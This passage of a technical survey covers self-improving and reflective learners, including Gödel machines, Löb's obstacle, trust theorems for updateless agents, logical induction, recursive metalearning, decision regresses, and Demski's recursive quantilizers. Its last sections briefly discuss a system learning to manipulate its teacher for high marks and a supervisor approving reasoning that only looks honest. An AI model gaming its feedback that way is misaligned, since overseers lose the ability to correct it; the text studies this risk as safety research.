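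If we added an axiom saying that everything provable from the initial axioms is true, the machine could approve a faster searcher that used only the initial axioms. The new searcher could not rely on the added axiom, so the machine would move one step down the sequence from T₃ to T₀.

Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove useful, because he thinks that humans cannot do much either when no proof exists. But humans regularly adopt improvements without proof. A mathematician who relies on arithmetic normally believes that its theorems are true, and would welcome a faster colleague who used the same arithmetic. She can act sensibly on that belief even though she cannot derive it from arithmetic.

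He also argues that undecidability results about infinite classes of functions matter little to a machine that will meet a limited number of events in its life. A finite machine could check that no proof its successor would have time to find leads to a bad decision, but if it checked them one at a time, it would already have done the successor's work. Versions of Löb's theorem also hold for reasoners with limited memory and processing speed, so a finite lifetime does not by itself remove the obstacle.

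Program Z is an example of what *Vingean Reflection*, by Fallenstein and Soares, is about: reasoning reliably about future versions of oneself that may be far more intelligent. The name refers to the novelist Vernor Vinge. Anyone who could predict a chess program's every move could play as well as it does. But a weaker player may still have good reason to expect the program to win, because of how it chooses its moves. Similarly, an agent that wants a more capable successor has to trust the successor's way of making decisions without knowing what it will decide. This trust is easy to justify informally but hard to justify by proof, because the most natural argument for it is that the successor reasons correctly from the same axioms.

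### Attempts to build one

Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber addressed the practical problem of building a Gödel machine in *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (2011). They had built a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, to run code that can inspect and rewrite itself. They used that experience to refine the original design, and described how different ways of organising the proof search would lead to different Gödel machines. Their work dealt with how a running program can gain full access to itself. A Gödel machine needs this access, but the access does not supply useful proofs. No full implementation has followed.

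Better theorem provers would shorten the search, but the designer would still need true axioms about the environment. Designers can write these for a puzzle or a sorting program, but nobody knows how to write axioms for a robot in a city that are both true and strong enough to prove that one learning procedure will earn more reward than another. Schmidhuber also left open which useful theorems a designer should add at the start so that the machine would not have to prove them itself. Later systems named after the Gödel machine, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, use tests instead of proofs.

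### Approving a successor without proof

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study agents that maximise expected utility without waiting for proof. They follow up Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They define one agent as trusting another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. An agent that trusts its later self has no motive to change how it makes decisions.

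They prove three theorems about *updateless decision theory*, a rule by which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would face. The first theorem applies to an agent that chooses a complete policy, a list of responses to every possible situation, in one calculation, and whose results depend only on how it behaves, not on how it arrives at that behaviour. Such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. For example, instead of rewiring itself today so that it will press a green button tomorrow, it can do equally well by planning to press the button and leaving its wiring alone.

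Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything in one calculation never has to trust a later decision. A realistic agent has to do some thinking when it meets a new situation. The other two theorems therefore concern an agent that chooses one response at a time.

Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. In one of their examples, it chooses between a red and a green button, forgets its choice, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other choice is red, then red is worth $4 to it and green only $2, so it may press red both times and miss the $10. It would have a good reason to turn itself into an agent that chooses complete policies, so the second theorem assumes that such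 problems do not arise. Demski and colleagues criticize their own theorem because the agent's trust comes from this assumption and not from anything the agent understands about its decisions.

The third theorem comes closer to Vingean reflection. The agent knows that its later self will follow the same decision rule, but does not need to know what that self will do. The theorem still assumes that the agent has no trouble coordinating with itself. It also limits each self-modification to changing the agent's response to exactly one situation, without triggering further modifications.

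The most demanding assumption is that the agent expects its later choice in a future situation to be worth at least as much as the response it now rates best. Suppose it rates that response at 9 but expects its later choice to be worth only 7, perhaps because it thinks it might make a mistake. It can then gain 2 by rewriting itself now to give the response it rates at 9. Demski and colleagues compare this assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and admit that the assumption nearly defeats their purpose.

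A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows the agent to be wrong about this value. The error does not grow in the proof, so an agent that undervalues its later choice by 2 may prefer a self-modification by at most 2. The agent can come to trust itself fully only if the error shrinks to zero as the agent learns, uniformly across all the situations that a self-modification could affect.

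These theorems avoid Löb's theorem, but they prove less than a Gödel machine needs. They give conditions under which an agent sees no advantage in changing itself, whereas a reflective learner has to recognise when changing its learning procedure would help. They also concern the agent's own beliefs, so an agent with badly mistaken beliefs could satisfy the conditions and go on trusting itself. The third theorem allows a change to the agent's response in only one situation, while a new learning procedure would change its responses in a vast number of them.

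Demski and colleagues expect that researchers can relax this last limit considerably, but that some limit will remain for agents that learn. The consequences of a permanent self-modification never end, so an agent cannot observe them all in finite time. The third theorem also requires the agent to hold probabilities about its own probabilities, and to know more about the consequences of its beliefs than any real computer could work out. For agents that cannot do this, Demski and colleagues start from a theory called logical induction, but they have not yet proved a theorem of this kind within it.

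## Logical induction and recursive metalearning: learned trust in one's own learning

A mathematician starting on a hard problem expects to understand it better in a month, although she has no proof that her later judgement will be sound. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a learner that comes to trust its later beliefs in a similar way. Demski and colleagues hope to use this theory to extend their results on trust to more realistic agents.

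The learner is uncertain about facts that follow from what it already knows. For example, the definition of π determines whether its 87,653rd digit is a 7, but until someone does the calculation, 10% is a reasonable probability. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A, and if the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is. A reasoner that followed the theory would therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant and colleagues wanted a standard for reasoners that haven't yet worked out everything their knowledge implies.

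### Beliefs as prices

Every day, the learner gives each sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, a price between 0 and 1. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 0.70 means a probability of 70%. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved sentences. The learner's task is to find good prices for sentences before the prover proves or disproves them.

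A *trader* is a program that buys and sells shares at these prices. To value a trader's holdings, Garrabrant and colleagues consider every way of assigning "true" and "false" to sentences that is still compatible with the prover's list. Let *W* be such an assignment, D*ₙ* the list on day *n*, and T₁, T₂, … the trader's daily trades, including the cash it pays or receives. The trader *exploits* the learner if the set of values

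{*W*(T₁ + … + T*ₙ*) : *n* ≥ 1, *W* compatible with D*ₙ*}

has a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, the trader risks a bounded amount and can gain without end. Suppose the learner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.50, a trader buys one share a day, and the prover reaches the sentence on day 10.

| Day | Shares held | Total paid | Lowest possible net worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $0.50 | −$0.50 |
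| 9 | 9 | $4.50 | −$4.50 |
| 10 | 10 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| 100 | 100 | $50.00 | $50.00 |

The trader never risks more than $4.50, and its worth grows by 50 cents a day forever. The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficiently computable trader can exploit the learner. A trader is efficiently computable if the time needed to work out its orders for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. A learner that meets the criterion is called a *logical inductor*.

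A trader can profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose the prover has shown that at least one of two sentences is true, and their prices are $0.20 and $0.30. Ten shares of each cost $5 in total and will pay at least $10. A trader therefore needs to recognise only one kind of mistake in the learner's beliefs, while the learner has to correct every kind that some efficient trader could profit from indefinitely.

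This forces the learner to learn patterns before the proofs arrive. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes longer and longer to run, and no proof covers all inputs at once. The prover can confirm each case only by running the program. If the learner's price on day *n* for "the output on input *n* is 0, 1 or 2" kept falling below 0.90, a trader could repeatedly buy one share, wait for the proof and collect at least 10 cents of profit, never risking more than $1 at a time. The price must therefore approach 1, even if the proof for input *n* arrives thousands of days after day *n*.

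### Finding the day's prices

Traders see the current day's prices before they trade, and the learner has to choose those prices with the trades in mind. This circularity can leave the learner with no good choice. For example, if the sentence being traded is "the price of this sentence today is below 0.50", a trader that buys whenever the price is below 0.50 and sells otherwise will profit at any price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require a trader's orders to change continuously with prices. If a trader buys at one price and sells at another, it must then do neither at some price in between.

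Their algorithm first merges the traders into one. It goes through a list that includes every efficiently computable trader, admits the *k*th on day *k*, and scales down that trader's orders so that the trader cannot lose more than *b* dollars. It does this for every whole-number budget *b*, weights each version by 2^(−*k*−*b*), and adds the orders together. If any trader on the list could exploit the learner, the combined trader could too, so the learner only has to guard against the combined trader.

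The proof that suitable prices exist uses a rule for adjusting them:

new price = max(0, min(1, old price + shares ordered))

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous rule of this kind leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. Suppose there is only one sentence, and the combined trader orders 2 × (0.7 − *p*) shares when its price is *p*. At 0.6 the trader buys 0.2 shares, which moves the price to 0.8. At 0.8 it sells 0.2 shares, which moves the price back to 0.6. Repeated adjustments would alternate between these two prices for ever, but 0.7 is a fixed point because the trader orders nothing at that price.

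At a fixed point, the trader buys only at a price of 1 and sells only at a price of 0, so it cannot profit whichever sentences turn out to be true. The algorithm tries possible prices one by one until it finds some close enough to a fixed point that the combined trader can gain at most 2^(−*n*) dollars on day *n*, or less than $1 over all time.

### What the inductor expects of its later self

The language of arithmetic can describe computer programs, including the inductor, so some sentences are about the inductor's own prices. In the long run, the inductor prices these sentences accurately, even ones like "the price of this sentence on day *n* will be below 0.80." As *n* grows, its price for such sentences approaches 0.80 so closely that no efficient trader can tell on which side of 0.80 it will fall.

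Its beliefs about its later beliefs are also sensible. If it regularly priced some kind of sentence at 0.40 and then raised the price to 0.60 a week later, a trader could buy early and sell late for a profit of 20 cents a time. Today's price must therefore approach the price that the inductor expects to give later. The *self-trust theorem* goes further and covers what the inductor believes on the condition that its later probability is high:

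E*ₙ*[1(φ*ₙ*) · Ind(P_f(*n*)(φ*ₙ*) > *pₙ*)] ≳ *pₙ* · E*ₙ*[Ind(P_f(*n*)(φ*ₙ*) > *pₙ*)]

E*ₙ* is the value the inductor expects on day *n*, and 1(φ*ₙ*) is 1 if the sentence φ*ₙ* is true and 0 if not. P_f(*n*) is the inductor's probability on a later day f(*n*), and *pₙ* is a threshold. Ind is 0 if the later probability is at or below the threshold, rises gradually just above it, and is 1 once the probability is clearly above it. The sign ≳ means that any shortfall on the left shrinks to zero as *n* grows. In words, if the inductor learns that it will later give a sentence a probability above *p*, it now gives the sentence a probability of roughly *p* or more.

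Suppose the inductor assigns a 25% chance to later giving a conjecture a probability of 0.84, and a 75% chance to giving it 0.20. Its probability for the conjecture today should be about 0.25 × 0.84 + 0.75 × 0.20, or 0.36. With a threshold of 0.80, the right-hand side of the theorem is 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20. The inductor must therefore assign a probability of at least about 0.20 to the conjecture being true and its later probability being above 0.80. Dividing by the 25% chance of the higher probability gives a conditional probability of at least about 0.80. If the inductor then learns that its later probability will be the higher one, its current probability should rise from 0.36 to about 0.80 or more, before it has seen whatever will cause the increase.

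The division shows that the inductor may put little trust in a later change of mind that it considers very unlikely. Suppose the left-hand side is still 0.01 short on some day. With a 25% chance of the high rating, the inductor might give the conjecture only 0.19/0.25, or 0.76, which is close to the theorem's bound of 0.8. If the chance of the high rating is 2%, the right-hand side is 0.016, and the same shortfall allows a probability of 0.006/0.02, or 0.30.

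The gradual threshold also means that the theorem requires trust only where the inductor cannot use exact knowledge of its later probability to outdo its later self. Take the sentence "my probability for this sentence on day f(*n*) will be below 0.50". If the inductor knew that its later probability would be exactly 0.50, the sentence would be false, so it should give the sentence a probability near 0 rather than adopt 0.50. If it knew only that the later probability would be extremely close to 0.50, it should answer roughly 0.50.

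### Belief in place of proof

A logical inductor avoids the Löbian obstacle because it never has to prove that its later prices are reliable. Löb's theorem limits what a theory can prove, but the inductor can give a sentence a high probability without a proof. It comes to act as if its later prices were trustworthy, because otherwise some trader could exploit it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that it does so, reasoning from outside the inductor.

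Arithmetic, whose axioms cannot prove their own consistency, illustrates the difference. If the axioms are consistent, then for any computable function g, however fast it grows, the inductor's probability that no proof of a contradiction has g(*n*) symbols or fewer approaches 1 as *n* grows. But its probability that no proof of a contradiction exists at any length converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1.

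The inductor also learns to distrust inconsistent theories. If an efficient method generates a series of them, the probability the inductor assigns on day *n* to the *n*th being inconsistent approaches 1 as *n* grows, even if the shortest contradiction is far too long for the prover to have found. This distinguishes the inductor from a program that trusts every theory until a contradiction turns up, which would also pass the first test but would be useless as an evaluator.

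Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, write that logical inductors "place strong trust in their own reasoning process". This trust applies only to the probabilities that the same algorithm will give after more days of computing. An agent deciding whether to install program Z, which doubles the speed of a Gödel machine's searcher, needs to trust a different program and judge its effect on reward. The self-trust theorem covers neither, although it shows that trusting a more capable version of oneself need not lead to paradox.

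### How long is the long run?

All these guarantees hold in the limit, and the inductor's early beliefs can be absurd. Before it has learned how "and" works, it might assign a probability of 1% to sentence A and 12% to "A and B". The usual formula for the probability of B given A then yields 1,200%. Garrabrant and colleagues cap such values at 100%, but the cap does not correct the underlying beliefs.

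No computable formula can predict in general when the beliefs will become good, either. Suppose one gave, for every theorem and every margin of error, a day after which the inductor's probability would be within that margin of 1. We could then decide whether any given sentence is provable by searching at the same time for a proof and for a day on which the sentence's probability was lower than the formula allowed for a theorem. One of the two searches would always succeed, because the probability of an unprovable sentence converges to a value below 1. But no program can decide provability in general, so no such formula exists.

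The algorithm is also far too slow to run. To test one candidate set of prices, it checks the combined trader's profit under every assignment of "true" and "false" to the traded sentences. Thirty sentences have about a billion such assignments, and the algorithm may have to test a vast number of candidates. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the running time as "abysmal" and present the algorithm as a theoretical model. They suggest that a version with a small set of simple traders and approximate prices might work well in a limited field, but they did not test one.

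### How far the inductor is a reflective learner

In Liu and Van Der Schaar's terms, the inductor has a good deal of metacognitive knowledge. It learns what its beliefs are, how they will change and how far to rely on them. But it does no metacognitive planning. Nobody can ask it to concentrate on Goldbach's conjecture, for instance, and it cannot decide that one question deserves more computation than another.

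Whether the inductor performs metacognitive evaluation is harder to judge. A trader can be any efficient program, including one that learns from its past trades, so the inductor does in a sense compare learning methods. A trader that has done well has more to spend and can move prices further, while one that has used up its budget drops out. The accounting is also harder to cheat than EURISKO's. A trader's worth depends on what its shares could still pay out, so bidding up the price of shares it already holds does not increase its worth.

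But the inductor cannot change its list of traders, their starting weights, the theorem prover or the method of setting prices. Its designers chose which traders to admit. If they had admitted only faster traders, such as those whose computing time grows in proportion to *n*, the inductor would run faster but miss more patterns. A reflective learner would need to determine which version suits its circumstances. The inductor could estimate, perhaps accurately, the probability that the faster version would do better, but it would carry on as before because its beliefs have no effect on its design.

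A logical inductor is not a reflective learner, because it cannot change how it learns. It does have a justified expectation that its later thinking will be better, which is the hardest part for a Gödel machine to achieve. An agent built around an inductor could use the inductor's probabilities to choose between learning procedures, but it would then need a reason to trust itself after the change, because the theorem applies only while the algorithm stays the same.

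### Agents that experiment with programs

A logical inductor has to wait for its theorem prover to supply results. *Vanessa Kosoy’s Shortform*, a thread of research notes on an internet forum, describes *metacognitive agents*, which instead choose what to compute. Such an agent acts on the outside world and observes the results. It can also run programs on a computer and observe their output, and it learns from both kinds of observation.

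An agent can usually run a program safely, but some mistakes in the outside world are permanent. If one of two doors leads to a pit, the agent cannot learn which by trying both. It may have detailed beliefs about the doors but no time to calculate the best plan from them, since such planning is intractable even in some small problems. Kosoy suggests that the agent treat those beliefs as a program it can query. It can then learn a simpler description of the situation, such as a list of the safe actions in each state, and use that to plan. One learning algorithm finds the description by running computations, and another learns how to act based on it.

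The agent's hypotheses about programs can be incomplete. A hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, any of which might be right, so the agent can believe that a program outputs only even numbers without any view on which ones. This matters because no hypothesis the agent can handle will describe the behaviour of all programs.

### Recursive metalearning

Kosoy uses these agents to define what it would mean for a learner to improve its own learning. She gives each hypothesis a *prior*, a starting belief about the more specific hypotheses compatible with it. The prior describes what would be left to learn if the hypothesis were true.

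For example, suppose a slow program takes a number from 0 to 999 and outputs 0 or 1. An agent that knows nothing about the program might have to run it 1,000 times to learn all its outputs. If the agent discovers that only the last digit of the input matters, it needs just ten runs, one for each last digit. An agent that knew this but still ran the program on every number would have learned the fact without learning to use it. A perfect reasoner would see at once that ten runs are enough, but a limited agent has to compute what the fact implies for its next experiments, and it can form hypotheses about that computation too.

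To do so, the agent needs a hypothesis of the form "the belief represented by this program is true". It may not know what that belief is, because the program might take too long to run. The hypothesis is also circular, since the belief is about programs and may concern the program that represents it. Kosoy handles this circularity with Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which extends Brouwer's theorem to rules that return a set of points instead of a single point.

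Suppose that there is only one uncertain claim, and that a program outputs a range of probabilities for it, from 0.6 to 0.8 if the claim is true and from 0.2 to 0.4 if it is false. An agent that gives the claim a probability *p* expects the program's range to run, on average, from 0.2 + 0.4*p* to 0.4 + 0.4*p*. If *p* is 0.5, the expected range is 0.4 to 0.6, which includes 0.5, so the agent's belief agrees with the belief it attributes to the program. If *p* is 0.9, the expected range is 0.56 to 0.76, and the two disagree. They agree for every *p* from 1/3 to 2/3, and this interval becomes the hypothesis. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that at least one such point always exists, so the hypothesis is never empty. The theorem does not show that the program's belief is true, which the agent still has to learn from experience.

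Applied to the program that represents a hypothesis's prior, this construction gives what Kosoy calls a *metahypothesis*. An agent is *recursively metalearning* if it meets two conditions:

1. It has a good enough regret bound for the hypotheses it can learn. The bound may be looser for more complex hypotheses.
2. For every hypothesis it can learn, it can also learn the metahypothesis, which must not be too much more complex than the original.

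*Regret* is the reward an agent loses by not having followed the best policy from the start, and a regret bound is a limit on that loss. If the best policy earns 10,000 units in 10,000 steps and the agent earns 9,400, its regret is 600, or 6%. If regret is bounded by 6 times the square root of the number of steps, it can be at most 6,000 after a million steps, or 0.6% of what the best policy would earn at the same rate. The largest share of reward the agent can lose therefore shrinks as it takes more steps.

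In the example of the slow program, the first condition requires the agent to benefit from the fact about last digits almost as much as if it had always known that fact. The second condition makes the metahypothesis something the agent can learn, so the same kind of bound applies to using the fact in later learning. Each metahypothesis has its own metahypothesis, so the agent can also learn how to use what it has learned about learning, without needing a separate learning algorithm for each level.

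However, the guarantee may weaken quickly from one level to the next. Kosoy suggests that a metahypothesis's complexity could be as high as a polynomial function of the original hypothesis's complexity. If each level squared the complexity, a hypothesis of complexity 10 would have a metahypothesis of complexity 100, and the next two levels would reach 10,000 and 100 million. A regret bound that grew in proportion would soon be too loose to be useful. If each level instead added 5, the complexity would be only 25 after three levels. How useful recursive metalearning would be in practice therefore depends on a growth rate that the definition doesn't specify.

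Such an agent would be closer to a reflective learner than a logical inductor is, because what it learned could change which experiments it ran next. Its underlying algorithm, its measure of complexity and the class of hypotheses it can consider would still be fixed. The regret bound would also be a theorem about the agent, not a check it performs. If its designers proved the bound, the agent could rely on its learning without evaluating it, much as the inductor does.

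Nobody seems to have proved such a bound or built such an agent. Kosoy described the idea in a 2023 talk and later posted it as an unpublished sketch, which doesn't define "good enough" or give an algorithm. No paper appears to have developed it since.

The same thread also discusses whether an agent that learns about programs would ever run out of structure to discover. It could always memorise one more output, but that would not help it much with other programs. Kosoy therefore proposes a stricter test, which requires that for every true hypothesis there is a more specific true one that the agent could not reach by adding any finite number of observed facts to the first. She thinks the actual behaviour of programs very probably passes this test, but she has not proved it.

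## Infinite hierarchies of evaluation: Lipman's decision model and Demski's learning at every level

An agent that chooses which computations to run, as Kosoy's would, must decide which ones are worth the effort, and deciding takes effort too. Economists face the same difficulty when they describe people who settle for a poor option because finding the best one would take too long. They often assume that such people weigh the time and effort of thinking against its benefits and pick the best way of deciding. But the best way of deciding may also be hard to find. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, still counts this regress of decisions about how to decide among the problems a theory of decisions by limited agents has to solve.

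### A decision with two levels of thinking

Suppose an agent can take either $100 or a prize that is worth $200 if a certain 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. The agent can see the number but has not tested it, and thinks the prize has a 40% chance of being worth $200. It could do a calculation to find out whether the number is prime. It thinks the calculation is equally likely to cost $10 or $90 in time and effort, and it can find out which by spending $5 on reading the calculator's manual.

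| Choice | Calculation | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take the $100 | 100 | $100 |
| Take the prize | 0.4 × 200 | $80 |
| Calculate, then choose | 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 100 − 50 | $90 |
| Read the manual, then calculate only if it costs $10 | 0.5 × (140 − 10) + 0.5 × 100 − 5 | $110 |

An agent that considers only whether to calculate will decide against it and take the $100. If it also considers how to find out whether to calculate, it will read the manual. A third level could reverse the decision again. If finding and reading the manual is equally likely to cost $5 or $45, that option is worth only $90 on average, which is less than the $100. It might then be worth paying a colleague $3 to say where the manual is, and so on.

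Comparing the options in the table also takes work. If that work costs the agent $12, the agent ends up with $98 on average and would have done better to take the $100 without thinking.

### Lipman's sequence of choice problems

The prize comes from Lipman's *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991), but the probabilities and costs do not. Lipman asked whether an economist could describe such an agent completely, counting every way of thinking about the decision as one of the agent's options and including all its uncertainty about those options.

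Lipman starts with a set of actions, A, and a set of states, S₀, which covers everything the agent considers possible. The states can include logical impossibilities, because an agent that has not tested whether a number is prime has to allow for both answers. A computation produces an output that depends on the state. A *decision procedure* begins with an action or a computation and specifies what to do after each possible output.

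If D(S) is the set of procedures that use computations about the states in S, the choice problems grow as follows:

D₀ = A, D₁ = D(S₀), D₂ = D(S₀ × S₁), D₃ = D(S₀ × S₁ × S₂), …

Each new set of states covers the uncertainty that the latest procedures introduce. In the example, calculating is a procedure in D₁, and its unknown cost belongs to S₁. Reading the manual first is a procedure in D₂, and the unknown cost of finding it belongs to S₂. Asking the colleague is a procedure in D₃. Lipman requires only that adding options does not change how the agent sees the options it already had.

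The sequence closes if it reaches a fixed point, where D = D(S). The options then include every way of investigating the uncertainty in S, and S covers all the uncertainty about those options.

Including every finite level is usually not enough. A procedure could perform a computation from the first level, then one that first becomes available at the second level, then one from the third, and so on without end. This procedure doesn't belong to any finite level, because it eventually uses computations from a higher one. But it becomes possible once all the levels are combined, so the combined set of options is incomplete.

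Lipman gives conditions under which the finite levels are enough. Each computation must have finitely many possible outputs and draw on finitely many levels, and the number of steps must have a finite bound. A procedure then contains finitely many computations, so it uses a highest level and already appears at the next one. Bounding only the number of steps would not be enough, because a first computation with infinitely many possible outputs could lead to a second computation from a different level after each output, and the two-step procedure would then use infinitely many levels.

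Without these conditions, he continues the sequence beyond the finite levels. The stage after all of them is called ω, the next is ω + 1, and there are further stages beyond any infinite collection of earlier ones. His first theorem gives the condition for a stage α that, like ω, has no stage immediately before it. The sequence closes at α exactly when, for every procedure *d* built from the states at that stage,

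cf(α) > max(ξ, #H_*d*)

Here ξ is the largest number of levels that one computation can draw on, and #H_*d* is the number of histories of computations and outputs that *d* can produce. The *cofinality* cf(α) is the length of the shortest sequence of earlier stages that has α as its limit. The cofinality of ω is infinite but countable, meaning we can number the sequence's members 1, 2, 3 and so on.

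If outputs are finite strings of letters and one computation can draw on at most countably many levels, then every procedure has at most countably many histories. The first uncountable stage is not the limit of any countable sequence of earlier stages, so all the computations in a procedure appear before some earlier stage, and the procedure was already an option there. The uncountable stage therefore adds nothing new, and the sequence closes. Lipman's second theorem limits the number of histories in a similar way for any set of outputs, so a long enough sequence always closes.

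The limit ξ is essential because if every possible assignment of outputs to states counted as a computation, there would always be more procedures than states, and the states could not cover the uncertainty about all of the procedures. Even at the fixed point, no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself.

### Optimal by the agent's own lights

Lipman concludes that economists can consistently assume that a limited agent chooses its best decision procedure, provided that "best" means best as the agent sees it. He asks what else could explain an agent's choice if it thinks one option is best but takes another. The economist uses the infinite sequence to show that a complete description exists. The agent does not work through the sequence, but picks whatever looks best to it before it has done any thinking.

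This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it places all the agent's limits in its perceptions, which Lipman takes as given and which "may be far from correct". If the manual in fact costs $60 to find and the agent is sure it costs $5, reading the manual is still its optimal choice in Lipman's sense. The proof also does not construct the fixed point for any particular agent or predict the agent's perceptions from the problem it faces. Lipman sees explaining how people form these perceptions as an important and difficult problem in its own right.

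The result therefore contains no advice for a limited agent. It also leaves out the $12 that the agent spent comparing its options, because an agent at the fixed point sees immediately which option it prefers. If seeing this took work, the economist would have to treat that work as another computation and model the preference the agent had before doing it.

### Regresses that never settle

Philippe Mongin and Bernard Walliser had analysed the regress in 1988 and reached different conclusions. Mongin's *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?* (2000) adapts their analysis to a firm choosing its output. He first rejects the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's view that a theory of intelligent action must be wrong if it leads to an infinite regress. Game theorists, for example, can harmlessly assume that each player knows the rules, knows that the others know them, and so on without end. For Mongin, a regress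 of decisions is harmless if the recommendation stops changing after some level.

The firm first looks for the output *d* that maximises its profit U(*e*, *d*) at the current wage *e*. A rule *r* that gives an output for each wage solves this problem. But the firm has to pay programmers to work out the rule, so at the next level it maximises

U(*e*, *r*(*e*)) − C₁(*e*, *r*)

where C₁ is the cost of the programming. The best rule may now be different. Finding it also costs something, C₂, which the firm counts only at the level after that. No calculation in the series includes its own cost, and Mongin argues that under plausible assumptions about costs the series typically never settles. He concludes that optimising can sometimes be positively irrational, though he acknowledges that this depends on the assumptions.

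Lipman assumes that a rule costs more if it can give more different results. Suppose the best output is 100 units at a low wage and 60 at a high one. At the low wage, "always make 100" earns the same profit before programming costs as a rule that covers both wages, and it costs less. The same is true of "always make 60" at the high wage. But choosing between these two rules means responding to the wage, so the cost of covering both wages returns one level up and at every level above that.

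The rule in this example never settles, but if all constant rules cost the same, the firm makes 100 units at the low wage and 60 at the high one, no matter which level it stops at. Different costs could change the output too, as they did for the agent with the manual. Mongin mentions that one could test for convergence by looking at the first-level decisions instead of the rule, though he finds this less plausible. This test seems more useful for a firm that only wants to know how much to make.

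Lipman and Mongin do not contradict each other. Lipman proves that the list of options eventually stops growing, but this does not imply that the recommendation would ever stop changing as an agent worked up through the levels.

### A cheap fixed rule

Computer scientists cannot leave the regress open, because a program has to do something. Around 1990, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed treating computations as actions and estimating the value of each one:

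value of computation = expected value of the action chosen afterwards − expected value of the action preferred now − cost of the time

Estimating a computation's value exactly would require considering every computation that might follow. Russell and Wefald avoided this by having the program evaluate one computation at a time, as though it had to act immediately afterwards. The program computes as long as some computation has a positive value. It does not calculate whether applying this rule is worth the time, because the rule takes little computation and its designers fixed it in advance.

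In the example, calculating is worth 140 − 100 − 50 = −$10, so the program rejects it. Reading the manual is worth −$5, because a program that had to act straight after reading would still take the $100. The rule therefore misses the best procedure, whose benefit comes from two steps together, and gives up $10 on average. But if comparing all the procedures costs $12, the program still ends up with $2 more on average than an agent that makes the comparison.

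The designer can check whether the rule is worth using by running the program on many decisions with and without it. But the program cannot change the rule, so if it misses useful pairs of computations, it will keep missing them until someone else changes the rule.

### Learning without a final standard

Abram Demski wants a learner in which no such rule is beyond correction. In *Learning Normativity* (2020), he asks how a machine could learn correct behaviour, roughly what people mean by "should", when no source of information about it is completely reliable. His main example is language. People make mistakes when they speak, so correct English is not just whatever they say. Grammar books leave out many of the rules, and even fluent speakers sometimes misjudge a sentence. Children still learn correct usage from imperfect examples, rules and corrections.

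Machine learning normally relies on a *loss function*, a formula that scores how badly the learner is doing. A designer who cannot write down what people value can have the machine learn it, but then has to specify what counts as learning it well. The machine could learn that too, but it would then need a loss function for learning to learn. Demski thinks each step helps, because people can say something useful at every level. He doubts that any level has a formula a machine could safely optimise without reservation.

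He therefore wants the system to learn at all levels. People can give feedback at only a few of them, so the levels must share what they learn. A preference for simple explanations, for example, is useful at almost every level. The system should also be able to accept uncertain feedback and reinterpret it later. For example, it might learn that its teacher's judgements are worse just before lunch, or that "weird" sometimes means "unusual" and sometimes "bad".

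Finally, Demski wants people to be able to give feedback on how the system thinks as well as on its answers. If a system finds that it can get high marks by manipulating its teacher, marking its answers will not discourage the manipulation, but the teacher could object to the reasoning that led to it.

### Why a supervisor is not enough

Demski requires that people can give feedback on any part of a system that adapts its behaviour, including the part that handles feedback. A designer could instead add a supervising level that receives feedback about the system's reasoning and adjusts the rest of the system, but Demski objects that the supervisor also reasons and can do so badly. If it learns to approve reasoning that merely looks honest, people can correct the reasoning it approves but not how it decides what to approve. A second supervisor added to correct the first would have the same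 problem.

Lenat protected code in EURISKO to prevent tampering, whereas Demski is concerned about a supervisor that learns, and so can go wrong even if nothing tampers with it. A supervisor that did not learn would avoid this danger, but it would have to be right from the start.

Feedback about reasoning must also generalise, since people cannot inspect every line of thought. Standard probabilistic learning generalises such feedback badly. Suppose a learner assigns 10% probability to each of two hypotheses that share suspicious code, and 80% to all other hypotheses. If the teacher rules out one suspicious hypothesis, the learner rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%. The other suspicious hypothesis rises from 10% to about 11%, although the teacher's objection should have counted against it.

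### Recursive quantilizers

As a first attempt to meet his requirements, Demski proposed a system built from *quantilizers*. A quantilizer chooses at random from the better options instead of taking the best. It needs a *safe distribution* of options (one in which disasters are rare), a value function to rank them, and a fraction *q* that sets how selective it is.

Suppose the safe distribution consists of 1,000 equally likely plans, one of them disastrous, and *q* is 10%. The quantilizer picks at random from the 100 plans with the highest value. If the value function ranks the disastrous plan first, a system that always takes the top-ranked plan will certainly choose it, while the quantilizer has a 1% chance of choosing it. In general, if a fraction *c* of the safe distribution is disastrous, the quantilizer's chance of choosing a disastrous plan is at most *c*/*q*.

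In the recursive version, the options are packages. Each package contains an answer to the user's question, a value function, a safe distribution and a fraction *q*. The system works as follows:

1. Draw three packages from a starting distribution.
2. Take the value function from one, the safe distribution from another and *q* from the third.
3. Quantilize with them to produce a new package.
4. Make more packages in the same way, and use them as the inputs for another round.
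5. Continue until another round no longer changes the distribution of packages, then draw one and give the user its answer.

At the end, the value functions that evaluate packages come from packages that similar value functions have evaluated. One process thus replaces infinitely many levels. People teach the system by marking a package as good or bad based on its answers or its reasoning. The system then gives less weight to starting distributions that tend to produce bad packages.

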